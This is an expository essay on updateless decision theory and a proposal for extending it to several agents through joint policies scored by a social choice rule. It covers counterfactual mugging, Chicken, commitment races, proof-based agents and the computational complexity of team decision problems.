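# Updateless decision theory for several agents: choosing joint policies and resolving conflicts of interest

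## Updateless decision theory and the proposal to extend it to several agents

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of how a single agent should make choices. An agent that follows it works out which complete plan of action looked best before it observed anything, then does what that plan prescribes for its actual situation. Agents that follow the more familiar theories first revise their beliefs based on what they have seen, then pick the best action given those beliefs. In ordinary decisions, the two procedures lead to the same behaviour. The behaviour can differ when someone else can predict the agent, because what the agent would do in one situation can then affect how well it does in another.

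That somebody else is usually another agent, yet UDT has no accepted extension to several agents with different goals. One proposal is that the agents should choose a plan for the whole group by scoring the candidates with a rule for weighing everyone's interests. They would coordinate because they agree on the rule. The proposal is only a few sentences long and leaves nearly everything unspecified. Its difficulties start with the single-agent theory it builds on.

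### Why an updateless agent pays

A policy gives an action for every observation the agent might make. With two possible actions, there are four policies if there are two possible observations and sixteen if there are four. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before observing anything. The expected utility of a policy is the average value of its outcomes to the agent, weighted by their probabilities. An updateless agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, whereas an updateful agent revises its probabilities after the observation and then picks the single action with the highest expected utility under the revised ones.

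The standard case where this matters is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor (2024) describes a version in *UDT1.01: The Story So Far*. Omega, an imaginary and nearly perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $10. On heads, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Omega explains all this and then reveals that the coin came up tails.

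An updateful agent refuses to pay. It has seen tails, so it assigns heads probability zero and counts paying as a $10 loss. An updateless agent compares policies using its probabilities from before the flip. The policy of paying on tails has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. The updateless agent therefore pays, even though it knows the coin landed tails and it will get nothing in return.

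Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that first set out UDT (though not yet under that name), presents the same problem as a short computer program, but with larger sums. The agent starts with $100, Omega asks for all of it on one side of the coin, and the reward on the other side is $10,000. If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that pays ends up with $5,050 on average and an agent that refuses ends up with $100. Paying is still better on average when Omega is far from perfect. Since the two sides of the coin are equally likely, a policy of paying only has to raise the chance of getting the $10,000 on the reward side by more than one percentage point.

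The main argument that paying is rational is that updateful agents disagree with themselves. Of the two theories that dominate the academic literature, causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about, and evidential decision theory ranks them by how well things can be expected to go given that the agent acts that way. Agents following either theory refuse to pay once they have seen the coin, but would have agreed if asked early enough. According to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), if Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent, the causal agent will agree only before the scan. Once the scan exists, the causal agent refuses even if the coin has not yet been revealed, because nothing it does now can alter the scan. An agent that can foresee such a reversal has a reason to bind itself in advance or rewrite its own decision procedure, while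 an updateless agent has no such reason. A common reply is that those who favor paying are answering a question about the best policy, those who favor refusing are answering one about the best act, and each answer is right for its own question. This may well be correct, but it does not help anyone who has to decide what sort of agent to be or to build.

Updateless agents refuse some demands for money. In a case called XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to deal with. Omega sends the owner a letter demanding $100, but only if either the house has termites or the owner will pay, and not both. Diffractor calculates that owners whose policy is to pay lose $199 on average, while those whose policy is to refuse lose $100. The updateless owner refuses because that policy has the better average result, which is also why it pays in counterfactual mugging.

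An updateless agent uses observations to work out which part of its plan applies, so it is also a misreading to say that it ignores evidence. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. An agent must state the probability of red before each draw, and a logarithmic rule scores its predictions. Judged from the prior, the best policy is to answer with the share of red balls among those remaining: 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red, and 3/8 after two. An updateful agent would give the same numbers. The updateless agent gives them because a plan that responds to the draws has a higher expected score than one that does not.

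### From single answers to whole policies

Dai usually gets credit for UDT, although Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* lists Nesov as a co-inventor. The theory has several versions, and the difference between the first two matters a great deal for groups.

In the 2009 version, now known as UDT 1.0, the agent receives an input X and looks for the best output Y for that input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the quantity to maximise as

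EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E of the world, U(E) is how much the agent values a history, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability of that history if the agent answers X with Y. The agent does not strike out the histories in which it receives some other input, and this is what makes the rule updateless. Nobody has a full account of where M should come from. Dai called it a "mathematical intuition" and left it as an open problem.

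Dai had assumed that an agent choosing the best output for each input would end up with the best policy overall. In *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy* (2010) he gave up that assumption because of an example in which Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose option A or option B without talking to the other, and they win a prize only if their choices differ.

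The copy that sees a 1 works out what follows if it answers A and what follows if it answers B. The other copy is running the same program on practically the same problem, and nothing in the comparison favours "A for 1, B for 2" over the reverse. If the program breaks ties alphabetically, both copies answer A and both lose. Readers of Dai's work pointed out that a UDT 1.0 agent could still win if its beliefs happened to link an A from one copy to a B from the other, but then the coordination was done by whoever supplied those beliefs.

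Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, has the agent choose the whole mapping f from inputs to outputs at once. In McAllister's notation, it maximises EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), and on receiving X it returns f(X). Of the four mappings in the example, "A for 1, B for 2" and "B for 1, A for 2" win, and the other two lose because they give both copies the same letter. The tie between the winning mappings is now harmless, because both copies run the same program and so break the tie the same way. They choose the same mapping, and each outputs the letter it assigns to that copy's number.

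UDT 1.0 can also fail in a different way. In an example from the LessWrong entry, an experimenter flips a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. If the agent sees heads and believes it would have chosen $10 on tails, it chooses $10, because choosing $20 would get it nothing. The same reasoning applies if it sees tails. The agent gets $10 even though $20 was available. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses $20 because it compares whole policies.

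A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. "Ten dollars on heads, ten dollars on tails" is a poor Nash equilibrium between the agent that sees heads and the agent that sees tails. Diffractor generalizes this by treating the versions of an agent that receive different observations as being like players in one large game, all with the same utility function. Even players with identical interests can be in an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another. A UDT 1.0 agent behaves like a player who takes the others' moves as fixed, while a UDT 1.1 agent chooses the moves for all the players.

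So UDT 1.1 already lets several agents optimise jointly, in the special case where they share one goal. They also share a prior and a program, which is why the tie-break in the two-copies example had no downside.

Dai first circulated a third version, UDT 2, in January 2011 and posted it publicly in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* (2019). Roughly, the agent goes back to an earlier state of belief, spends a short time there looking for a good procedure for making the choice, and then runs that procedure on everything it knows now. The agent's current values guide the search, but an agent that reasons from a state in which it does not know who or where it is perhaps should not know what it wants either. Dai wrote that he was not very happy with UDT 2. It plays little part in the work on groups, and "updateless" below means choosing a whole policy by its expected value under the prior, as in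 UDT 1.1.

### Two games with conflicting interests

When the players want different things, "the best combination of moves" has no obvious meaning. Two small games show most of the problems this causes. In each table cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

The Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players prefer mutual cooperation. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player could be better off without another being worse off. Mutual defection is the only outcome in the table that is not Pareto-optimal. Even the outcomes where only one player defects are Pareto-optimal, so Pareto-optimality is a weak standard that does not require fairness.

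A simplified version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

| | Straight | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Swerve | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the usual version a crash is far worse than a double swerve, but here both are worth 0 to keep the arithmetic easy. The two cells in which the drivers choose different actions are Nash equilibria and Pareto-optimal. Each driver prefers the one in which it goes Straight, but if both aim for their favourite, they crash. This is the equilibrium selection problem, in which a game has several stable outcomes and the players may aim at different ones.

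Randomising separately does not help much. In a third equilibrium, each driver goes Straight with probability 2/3 and averages only 2/3, less than the 1 a driver gets by always swerving for an opponent who always goes Straight. If both drivers randomise evenly, they average 0.75, because half the time they do the same thing. They do much better by correlating their choices. If both watch the same coin and agree that the first goes Straight and the second swerves on heads, and the reverse on tails, they never collide and each averages 1.5. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, since a driver who expects the other to follow the coin does best by following it too.

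In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the players can easily see that mutual cooperation is the attractive symmetric outcome, but they lack a reason to stick to it. Flipping a coin to decide who defects alone would not help, because each player would average 1.5, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation. A theory for several agents therefore has to deal with both settling on one of several outcomes, which is the main problem in Chicken, and making that outcome hold.

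### The proposal

Single-agent UDT can be applied to dealings with other agents. In the LessWrong entry's example, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Once Bob has stolen, carrying out the threat only makes her worse off, so an updateful Alice lets it go, and Bob steals because he foresees this. An updateless Alice can adopt the policy of following through, and if that policy makes theft unlikely enough, she rarely has to do so. But this analysis treats Bob as part of Alice's environment. Bob may also be updateless, with his own policy for responding to threats, and decision theory researcher Abram Demski has argued that updateless agents who each choose a policy separately can do badly together.

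The proposal that the agents choose jointly comes from a comment by the user StrivingForLegibility on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a post of 8 February 2024. StrivingForLegibility suspected that generalising updatelessness to several agents would involve optimising over the space of joint policies, using social choice theory to score them. A joint policy specifies one policy for each agent, and a shared random signal, such as the drivers' coin, may coordinate them. A social choice rule ranks joint policies by how well they serve all the agents together. StrivingForLegibility added that agreeing at this higher level on "how conflicts of interest should be resolved" seemed a plausible way for the agents to coordinate on policies that are good for the group.

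The comment is a tentatively worded conjecture about what a theory would look like, and it contains no theorem or algorithm. A UDT 1.1 agent looks for the policy f with the largest EU(f). The natural reading of the conjecture is that a group looks for the joint policy (f₁, …, fₙ) with the largest W(EU₁, …, EUₙ), where EUᵢ is the expected utility of the joint policy to agent i and W is the social choice rule. With a single agent, or with several that share a goal and a prior, any sensible W reduces to UDT 1.1. StrivingForLegibility also hoped that agents using this approach would not have to predict one another's reasoning to find a best response to it, which becomes harder as the other agents become more complicated.

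To use this proposal, agents need several things that Dai's two copies already had. They need a way to search the joint policies, which are numerous even in toy cases. Two agents with sixteen policies each have 256 joint policies, not counting those that use a coin flip. They also need a way to score joint policies. In Chicken, the payoffs add up to 3 when either driver goes Straight and the other swerves, and a coin flip between these outcomes also gives an expected total of 3. A rule that maximises the sum therefore cannot choose among the three, while a rule that looks first to the worse-off driver picks the coin flip. Expected utilities also depend on beliefs, so two agents with different priors can disagree about what a joint policy is worth to each of them.

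Enforcement is another problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any reasonable score is higher for mutual cooperation than for mutual defection, but each player still gains by defecting if the other cooperates. One possible remedy is a logical handshake, in which each agent plays its part because it has verified that the others will play theirs.

The most important assumption is that the agents agree on the rule. If one driver's rule selects the coin and the other's selects "I go Straight", they will crash whenever the coin sends the first driver Straight, even if each faithfully carries out its own joint policy. Soto argued elsewhere in the same discussion that updateless agents with different priors, or different notions of fairness, may adopt incompatible policies, and he had seen no convincing argument that even very intelligent agents would converge. He also argues in his post that just thinking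 about the other agents can reduce an agent's bargaining power, which would make it harder for the agents to discover whether they agree.

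## Why separate policy choices fail when several agents are updateless

Abram Demski argued in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that updateless agents cannot rely on doing well together if each picks a policy alone. If they could, they would not need to choose jointly. Separate choice once looked workable because an updateless agent can adopt a policy that gives others a reason to cooperate, as Alice does with Bob. Demski mostly thinks of UDT as the ideal among decision theories, but he had come to believe that it is wrong in spirit and not only in detail.

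### Two agents cannot both move first

Suppose an updateless driver plays Chicken against an updateful one, and each can find out the other's strategy, as game theory usually assumes. The updateless driver adopts the policy of going Straight no matter what. The updateful driver learns this, takes it as given, and has to choose between swerving for a payoff of 1 and crashing for 0. It swerves, and the updateless driver gets 2, the highest payoff in the game. The updateful driver gains nothing by threatening to go Straight as well, because the other driver's policy does not respond to threats and the updateful driver will still prefer 1 to 0 when it has to choose.

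Demski describes this as the updateless agent deciding "before" the other in logical time. The updateless driver's policy is an input to the other driver's reasoning, but not the other way round, even if both turn the wheel at the same instant.

Two updateless drivers cannot both be first in this sense. Demski compares their position to everyone having to write down a decision simultaneously without peeking, which is a poor way to coordinate. For example, suppose each driver can choose between two policies. A Firm driver always goes Straight. A Yielding driver makes the best reply to a Firm opponent and follows a shared coin flip if the opponent is also Yielding.

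| | Firm | Yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Yielding | 1, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |

This is Chicken again, with policies in place of actions. Each driver wants to be Firm if the other is Yielding, and Yielding if the other is Firm. Let p be the prior probability a driver assigns to meeting a Firm opponent. Being Firm is then worth 2(1 − p) and being Yielding is worth p + 1.5(1 − p), so Firm is better whenever p is below 1/3. If p is below 1/3 for both drivers, both will be Firm and they will crash, even though neither has made a mistake in applying UDT. A driver could avoid the crash by looking at the other's choice first, but that is the Yielding policy, which gets 1 against a Firm opponent while the opponent gets 2.

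Choosing a policy is also harder than choosing an action. Policies are more complicated, and an agent that wants others to react to its policy has to settle on it early and keep it predictable. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision", an early description of what others now call a commitment race.

### Finding out which equilibrium one is in

Neither driver can work out from its own calculation which of Chicken's equilibria the other is aiming at. According to Demski, most accounts of how players arrive at the same equilibrium rely on them playing the game many times, either in reality or in imagination. In the imagined version, known as fictitious play, each player makes the best reply to how often the other has chosen each action so far.

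In Chicken, a driver who expects the other to go Straight with probability q gets 2(1 − q) from Straight and q from Swerve, so it should swerve once q exceeds 2/3. Suppose the first driver's record shows the second going Straight three times out of four, and the second driver's record shows the first mostly swerving. The first swerves and the second goes Straight, and each further round reinforces this pattern, so their history determines which equilibrium they reach. If they start with identical records, they make the same move in every round and get 0 every time, so learning can coordinate the drivers only if they differ in some way.

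An agent that chooses its policy before consulting any such record cannot use this method. Demski therefore concludes that equilibrium selection requires updateful reasoning in some sense. The updating might be purely logical, meaning that the agent revises its beliefs based on its own thinking and not on what it observes. He still thinks it wise to be updateless about observations, but he is uncomfortable treating logical and empirical uncertainty so differently and suspects that they can't be clearly separated.

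Learning also has a drawback, because players who learn from repeated play can exploit the repetition. The folk theorems show that patient players of a repeated game can sustain almost any pattern that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, either player can secure 1 per round by defecting. In one possible pattern, the column player always cooperates and the row player defects in two rounds out of every five, so the row player averages 2.4 and the column player 1.2. If any departure from this pattern triggers permanent mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium, the column player does better by continuing to cooperate.

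Updatelessness adds equilibria even when a game is played only once. In the case of Alice's threat, "Bob never steals and Alice always retaliates" is a Nash equilibrium, and so is "Bob always steals and Alice never retaliates". Game theorists often discard the first by reasoning backwards from the end of the game, when retaliating no longer benefits Alice. An updateless Alice would retaliate anyway, so that argument doesn't apply to her. But an updateless Bob could steal regardless of Alice's policy, which would make her threat pointless, so both outcomes are possible.

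According to Demski, the problem of getting updateless agents to cooperate becomes one of keeping them out of bad equilibria. He likens this to turning the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but either can safely hunt a hare alone. He also interprets a well-known logical model of cooperation as a repeated-game strategy.

Demski says that this is far from a proof, and the step from "most accounts use learning" to "selection requires learning" is the weakest. He grants that agents can reach an equilibrium without learning but finds the known set-ups artificial. The joint-policy proposal would be another set-up without learning, since the agents would compute the same outcome from the same rule. Whether it is less artificial depends on how they came to share the rule.

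### Why the single-player theory does not carry over

UDT's success with one agent has a fairly simple explanation. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, by the pseudonymous writer cousin_it (2014), represents the theory as a tree of possible plays, a standard object in game theory. Each play starts at the root and ends at a leaf with a utility. Chance chooses the branch at some nodes and the player chooses at others. The player's nodes are grouped into information sets, and the player knows which set it has reached but not which node within the set. The solution is the strategy with the highest expected utility, calculated from the root.

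In counterfactual mugging, tails leads to a node where the agent decides whether to pay, and heads leads to one where Omega's simulation of the agent faces the same decision. The agent cannot tell these nodes apart, so they form one information set, and the agent makes one choice that applies at both. Dai's two copies become one player who moves twice, with a separate information set for each number. cousin_it points out that the model does not require the probability of being at one node of an information set instead of another, which people argue about in puzzles involving copies or memory loss.

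The tree cannot represent an agent's uncertainty about its own unfinished calculations. cousin_it gives the example of Agent Simulates Predictor, where a predictor decides how to fill some boxes by forecasting the agent's choice, but the agent has enough computing power to work out the forecast. Demski adds that the model also fails with more than one agent, and he sees these two failures as the limits of UDT as a concept.

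Several players can safely be treated as one when every outcome has the same utility for all of them. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* argues that in any game where all players have the same utility function, "everyone uses UDT" is a Nash equilibrium and gives everyone their highest possible expected utility. The post concludes that an agent can use UDT without assuming the others do. This conclusion is slightly too strong when several policies tie for best. In Dai's example, if one copy follows "A for 1, B for 2" and the other, running a different program, follows "B for 1, A for 2", both answer A and lose.

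In the Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, each leaf of the game tree has two payoffs, one for each player. "The strategy with the highest expected utility from the root" no longer identifies a single strategy, because the best strategy for one player is not the best for the other. Game theory looks for an equilibrium instead of a maximum, and Chicken has three equilibria.

### Is there a best way to play?

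Perhaps we shouldn't expect any theory to play every game well. Replying to Demski, cousin_it argued that multiplayer games have no best player, because which player does best depends on who else is playing. Another commenter argued that if a game has several Nash equilibria and different players aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on the opponent. In Chicken, for example, the best reply is to swerve if the other driver always goes straight, and to go straight if the other driver always swerves.

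Strategies that respond to the opponent have the same problem. Yielding copes with both of those drivers, but Firm does better than Yielding against a Yielding opponent. Even a strategy that recognised all of these opponents and responded correctly to each could meet an opponent designed to go Straight against it and swerve for everyone else.

Demski accepted the argument on its own terms but thought it was a bad way to think about games. Nash equilibrium assumes that the players somehow know which equilibrium they are in, which is doubtful when there are several. A result about Nash equilibria therefore may not carry over to a better model. He also noted that single-agent decision theory has no strategy that is best in every environment either. It does have a best strategy given the agent's uncertainty about its environment, and he found that satisfying in a way that game theory is not.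 He wanted game theory to be an application of decision theory, with no special reasoning for other agents.

cousin_it replied that game theory does not care how players reason, or whether they reason at all. It applies to the mating strategies of lizards, and it shows that no player can think its way out of a situation alone. On this view game theory sets a limit on what any decision theory can achieve. The two positions are compatible if Demski's demand is only for a sensible way to form expectations about other players. They conflict if he hopes that a better decision theory will, on its own, bring a player to a good outcome whomever it meets.

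### A proof-based agent plays Chicken

The same discussion contains a more concrete test. One commenter claimed that other agents cannot exploit a UDT agent for thinking longer. Suppose a clever driver, knowing that UDT agents swerve for madmen, turns itself into a madman who never swerves. The commenter argued that the UDT agent should crash into this particular madman, because its readiness to do so would have stopped the clever driver from changing in the first place. To make the claim precise, the commenter defined the agent by a formula:

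UDT = argmaxₐ maxᵤ □("UDT = a ⇒ utility ≥ u")

The box means "there is a proof that". For each action a, the agent finds the highest utility u that it can prove the action guarantees, then takes the action with the highest guarantee. Against its own copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can prove that if it cooperates, the copy does too, so cooperating guarantees a utility of 2 and the agent never gets less.

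In the usual version of Chicken, where the players lose little if both swerve, swerving guarantees at least the payoff for giving way. Going straight guarantees nothing better than a crash unless the agent can prove that its opponent will swerve. Without such a proof, the agent therefore swerves.

Another commenter asked what a human should do against such an agent if it had far more computing power and could simulate the human's decision within its proofs. The human should go Straight, because the agent will prove that the human does so and will then swerve. The first commenter conceded this and explained why the weaker party wins. A human who assumes that the agent's proof system is consistent knows that the agent will never prove anything false about the human. The agent cannot prove that its own system is consistent, so the human can predict the agent better than the agent can predict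 itself.

The agent loses because it proves what its opponent will do and then treats the result as fixed. Its formula is updateless about observations but fully updateful about theorems, so the agent gives way to a stubborn opponent just as the updateful driver did. The commenter who raised the case said that the agent would need logical updatelessness, meaning that even after proving its opponent will go Straight, it would still choose as though its own policy could affect the opponent's choice. Nobody in the exchange knew how to build such an agent in general.

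*Modal Chicken* describes a similar contest between agents defined in mathematical logic. CarefulBot is meant to swerve exactly when its opponent does not. AstuteBot reasons in a stronger proof system, with added axioms stating that the weaker systems are consistent. It looks for a proof that if it goes Straight, its opponent will prove that it does and swerve. AstuteBot goes Straight against CarefulBot, which swerves, but CarefulBot and AstuteBot both swerve against an agent that never swerves. The post is a first attempt and acknowledges in its last line that everything in it may be nonsense, but it fits the human's victory, since in both cases the winner relies on the consistency of the loser's proof system. When two AstuteBots meet, neither has that advantage and both swerve.

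### Asymmetric games

Separate policy choices may fail even when the agents are similar. If two agents run the same program, each can reason that whatever it decides, the other decides too. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* sets out this standard argument for cooperating with one's twin but disputes that it works in realistic cases. The argument also has problems when the twins are in different positions.

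*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* presses this objection against functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks what would follow if that function returned one action or another. In the post's example, an experimenter clones a deterministic agent and randomly makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate. Each learns its own role and cannot communicate with the other. The inmate's payoff comes first:

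| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

The guard considers what happens if FDT returns "cooperate" or "defect" for an agent that has learned it is a guard. The inmate's action depends on a different output, the one FDT returns for an agent that has learned it is an inmate. Changing the guard's output doesn't change the inmate's, so the guard treats the inmate's action as fixed and gains by defecting. The inmate reasons the same way, so both defect and get −1 and 0 when they could have had 3 and 4. An agent that knew in advance it would enter this game would not want to be an FDT agent.

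The post argues that a common source need not make the two outputs move together, because a function can consistently return different actions for guards and inmates. Even if the outputs do have a common source, FDT's procedure sets one of them directly, which cuts its link to that source.

Choosing a policy fixes this, as in the move from UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1. With an even chance of each role, "cooperate in either role" is worth 3.5 on average, "defect in either role" is worth −0.5, and each of the mixed policies is worth 0.5. A commenter, Menotim, pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT also chooses policies. The poster accepted this and narrowed the objection to the version of FDT that the original paper sets out in full.

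This repair depends on the experimenter assigning the roles after making the copies. Before the assignment, both copies face the same odds, so they can use the same expected utility calculation. Suppose instead that two agents with different programs have always been guard and inmate, and each cares only about its own payoff. Each agent has only one observation to plan for, so its policy is just an action, and that action does not determine what the other agent will do. Each does better by defecting, so choosing policies separately gives the same bad result as choosing actions. Under the joint-policy proposal, the agents would choose among pairs of policies, but they would need something to replace the single expected utility that the copies shared.

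### Problems that remained open in 2023

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai wrote that he was not sure UDT was on the right track. He listed seven problems that work on UDT had exposed and knew of no definitive solution to any of them. He thought most were "wide open", and still thought so after Vanessa Kosoy, another decision theory researcher, replied that her research was making progress on them.

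Several of the seven problems Dai raises involve groups of agents. Dai writes that game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for agents that use causal decision theory, and that there is no clear way to implement the most obvious idea of logical updatelessness. UDT also assumes that an agent can read its own source code and so treat the correlation between its decisions and other agents' decisions as a mathematical question. Humans cannot read their own source code, and it is unclear how they should reason about such correlations.

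He also describes a population of mostly UDT agents and a few causal ones, who are paired at random for a single Prisoner's Dilemma and can't tell which type they have met. If 90% are UDT agents and they all cooperate, they average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which beats the 1 they would get if they all defected. The causal agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. A causal agent in this population would lose by becoming a UDT agent, which weakens the argument that agents following other theories would want to rewrite themselves as updateless ones.

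One reply is that the advantage comes from being in the smaller group, not from using causal decision theory. If two groups each play to maximise their own average, the smaller one gains by defecting against the larger. But a UDT minority gains no such advantage over a causal majority. The causal agents still defect, so the UDT agents can do no better than defect as well, and everyone gets 1. An agent can therefore gain by staying out of a joint policy if others cannot tell it apart from the cooperators, even when the policy benefits everyone who takes part.

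## Searching over joint policies

If the two drivers in Chicken accept the proposal and look together for a good pair of policies, they need a precise definition of a good pair, a way to find one, and some assurance that both will find the same one.

### The problem the agents solve

Agent i has a set Yᵢ of possible observations and a set Aᵢ of possible actions. Its policy fᵢ assigns an action to every observation, and the joint policy is f = (f₁, …, fₙ). The state of the world, s, determines what each agent observes, yᵢ(s). For now, all the agents share a prior P over states. If uᵢ is agent i's utility function, the joint policy is worth

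EUᵢ(f) = Σ P(s) · uᵢ(s, f₁(y₁(s)), …, fₙ(yₙ(s)))

to agent i, where the sum runs over states. Each joint policy therefore yields a list of n expected utilities, and the group looks for the f that maximises W(EU₁(f), …, EUₙ(f)). The choice of W, the social choice rule, can stay open, since most of the difficulties with the search arise whatever it is.

If all the agents have the same utility function, this is a team decision problem, which economists and control engineers have studied for decades. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) describes the problem in nearly the same terms, except that the agents minimise a quantity instead of maximising one.

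In the formula, policies affect payoffs only through the actions agents actually take. That is too narrow for counterfactual mugging, where Omega pays according to what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. The joint version of UDT 1.1 would instead use EUᵢ(f) = Σ M(f, E) · Uᵢ(E), where M gives the probability of each history E if the agents follow the joint policy f. Ordinary team problems are a special case, so the general problem is at least as hard.

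### What a shared coin adds

The drivers in Chicken observe nothing before they act, so a policy is just an action and there are four joint policies, one for each cell of the payoff table.

In the equilibrium where each driver randomises separately, they average only 2/3 each because they choose different actions just 4/9 of the time. Other separate mixtures do better, but if both drivers get the same average, it is at most 0.75 each, half of what they get from a shared coin.

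The coin counts as an observation in the formal definition. Each driver now sees heads or tails, so each has four policies, and there are sixteen joint policies. In one of them, the first driver goes Straight on heads and swerves on tails, and the second does the reverse.

More generally, the agents can hold a lottery that picks joint policy f with probability t and joint policy g otherwise. Since expected utility is an average, the lottery is worth t · EUᵢ(f) + (1 − t) · EUᵢ(g) to agent i. On a graph with one driver's payoff on each axis, varying t traces the straight line between the points for f and g. The reachable payoffs therefore form a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole line between any two of its points. In Chicken, this set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2). Drivers who randomise separately can reach all three corners but no point between (2, 1)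 and (1, 2), because they would have to randomise without ever choosing the same action.

Whether the lottery improves the score depends on W. *Non-signaling Approximations of Stochastic Team Problems* (2019) points out that a team with a single shared cost gains nothing from randomising, since an average of several results cannot beat the best of them. The same is true if W is a weighted sum of utilities. The lottery helps if W also depends on how the agents divide the total. Even then, two agents never need a lottery over more than two joint policies to reach a Pareto-optimal pair of payoffs, because every such pair lies on an edge of the convex set.

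### How hard the search is

An agent with two actions and ten possible observations has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, and two such agents have 1,048,576 joint policies. A computer can score all of those. But if the agents can also watch a coin flip, each has to plan for twenty situations instead of ten, and the number of joint policies rises to about 1.1 trillion. The number grows much more when agents act repeatedly. An agent that makes ten moves, with one yes-or-no observation between each move and the next, needs an action for each of 1,023 possible histories, so the number of its policies has 308 digits.

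A clever method doesn't have to try every candidate. If two agents on a team could share their observations before acting, they could consider each of the 100 pairs of observations separately and pick the best of four action pairs for each, which would take 400 evaluations. Without communication, each agent's action for a given observation has to suit everything the other might have seen, so the choices all depend on each other.

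In *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied a simple version with no probabilities. For each pair of observations, only some pairs of decisions are acceptable, and the problem is to determine whether two agents who cannot communicate have policies that always produce an acceptable pair. If each agent has two options, each restriction links two yes-or-no choices, so a computer can solve the problem in time proportional to its size. If one agent has a third option, the problem becomes NP-complete, which means a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems where none is known.

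Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, proved that minimising a team's expected cost is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even if each member has only two options and every cost is 0 or 1. They trace the difficulty to the difference between a joint policy that no single member can improve and one that is best for the team. The first kind is fairly easy to find, but there is no simple test of whether it is also the second kind. UDT 1.0 agents can likewise get stuck on a joint policy that no single agent can improve, even though a better one exists.

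Some team problems are easy to solve. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites Radner's result that when all the uncertain quantities follow normal distributions and the cost is quadratic, there are optimal policies that are linear functions of the observations. Tsitsiklis and Athans give a fast method for finding acceptable decisions when two agents measure the same quantity with small, bounded errors, since each can then rule out most of what the other might have seen.

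Agents that act over many steps face a harder problem. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, compares three versions of controlling a system that changes over time. If one agent sees the system's full state, it can find the best policy in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If it sees only part of the state, the problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If two or more agents each have their own partial view, the problem is complete for NEXP, a class known to contain problems with no polynomial-time method. It follows that no polynomial-time method exists for several agents, and unlike the NP results, this does not depend on an unproven conjecture. It holds even if the number of steps is smaller than the number of states.

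Their proof uses a tiling puzzle on a grid that may be exponentially larger than its description. Each agent receives the coordinates of one square and must say which tile belongs there. Neighbouring tiles have to be compatible, and the agents cannot talk, so they are certain to pass only if both answer from one valid tiling of the whole grid. Finding a good joint policy therefore means solving the puzzle.

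These results describe the worst case, and many real problems have structure that makes them easier. The results hold even when all the agents have identical interests. A method for agents with conflicting interests would have to handle that case too, so it cannot be faster in general. Approximation doesn't avoid the difficulty in general either, since Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that approximating the optimum is in the same complexity class.

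### How much modelling the search avoids

StrivingForLegibility hoped that agents searching for a joint policy would not have to predict one another's reasoning, and this is partly right. To compute the expected utilities, an agent needs to know what the others might observe, what they can do and what they want, but not how they think. The agent also avoids the regress in which each driver tries to work out what the other expects it to expect.

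An agent that already knows the other's policy, however, can find its best reply one observation at a time. With ten observations and two actions, this takes twenty evaluations, while the joint search covers over a million candidates. Whether the joint search is less work overall depends on how hard the other agent is to predict. It could well be less work when the other agent is very complicated and the game is simple.

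A driver also still has to know that the other uses the same W, how the other chooses between candidates with equal scores, and how far the other's search has got. These are narrower questions than "what will the other driver do?", and an agent that can inspect the other's program may be able to answer them. But a wrong answer to any of them can still cause a crash.

### Sharing the work

Agents that agree on W can divide the search between them. When one agent finds a candidate, the others can check its score themselves, so they don't need to trust that agent or understand its method.

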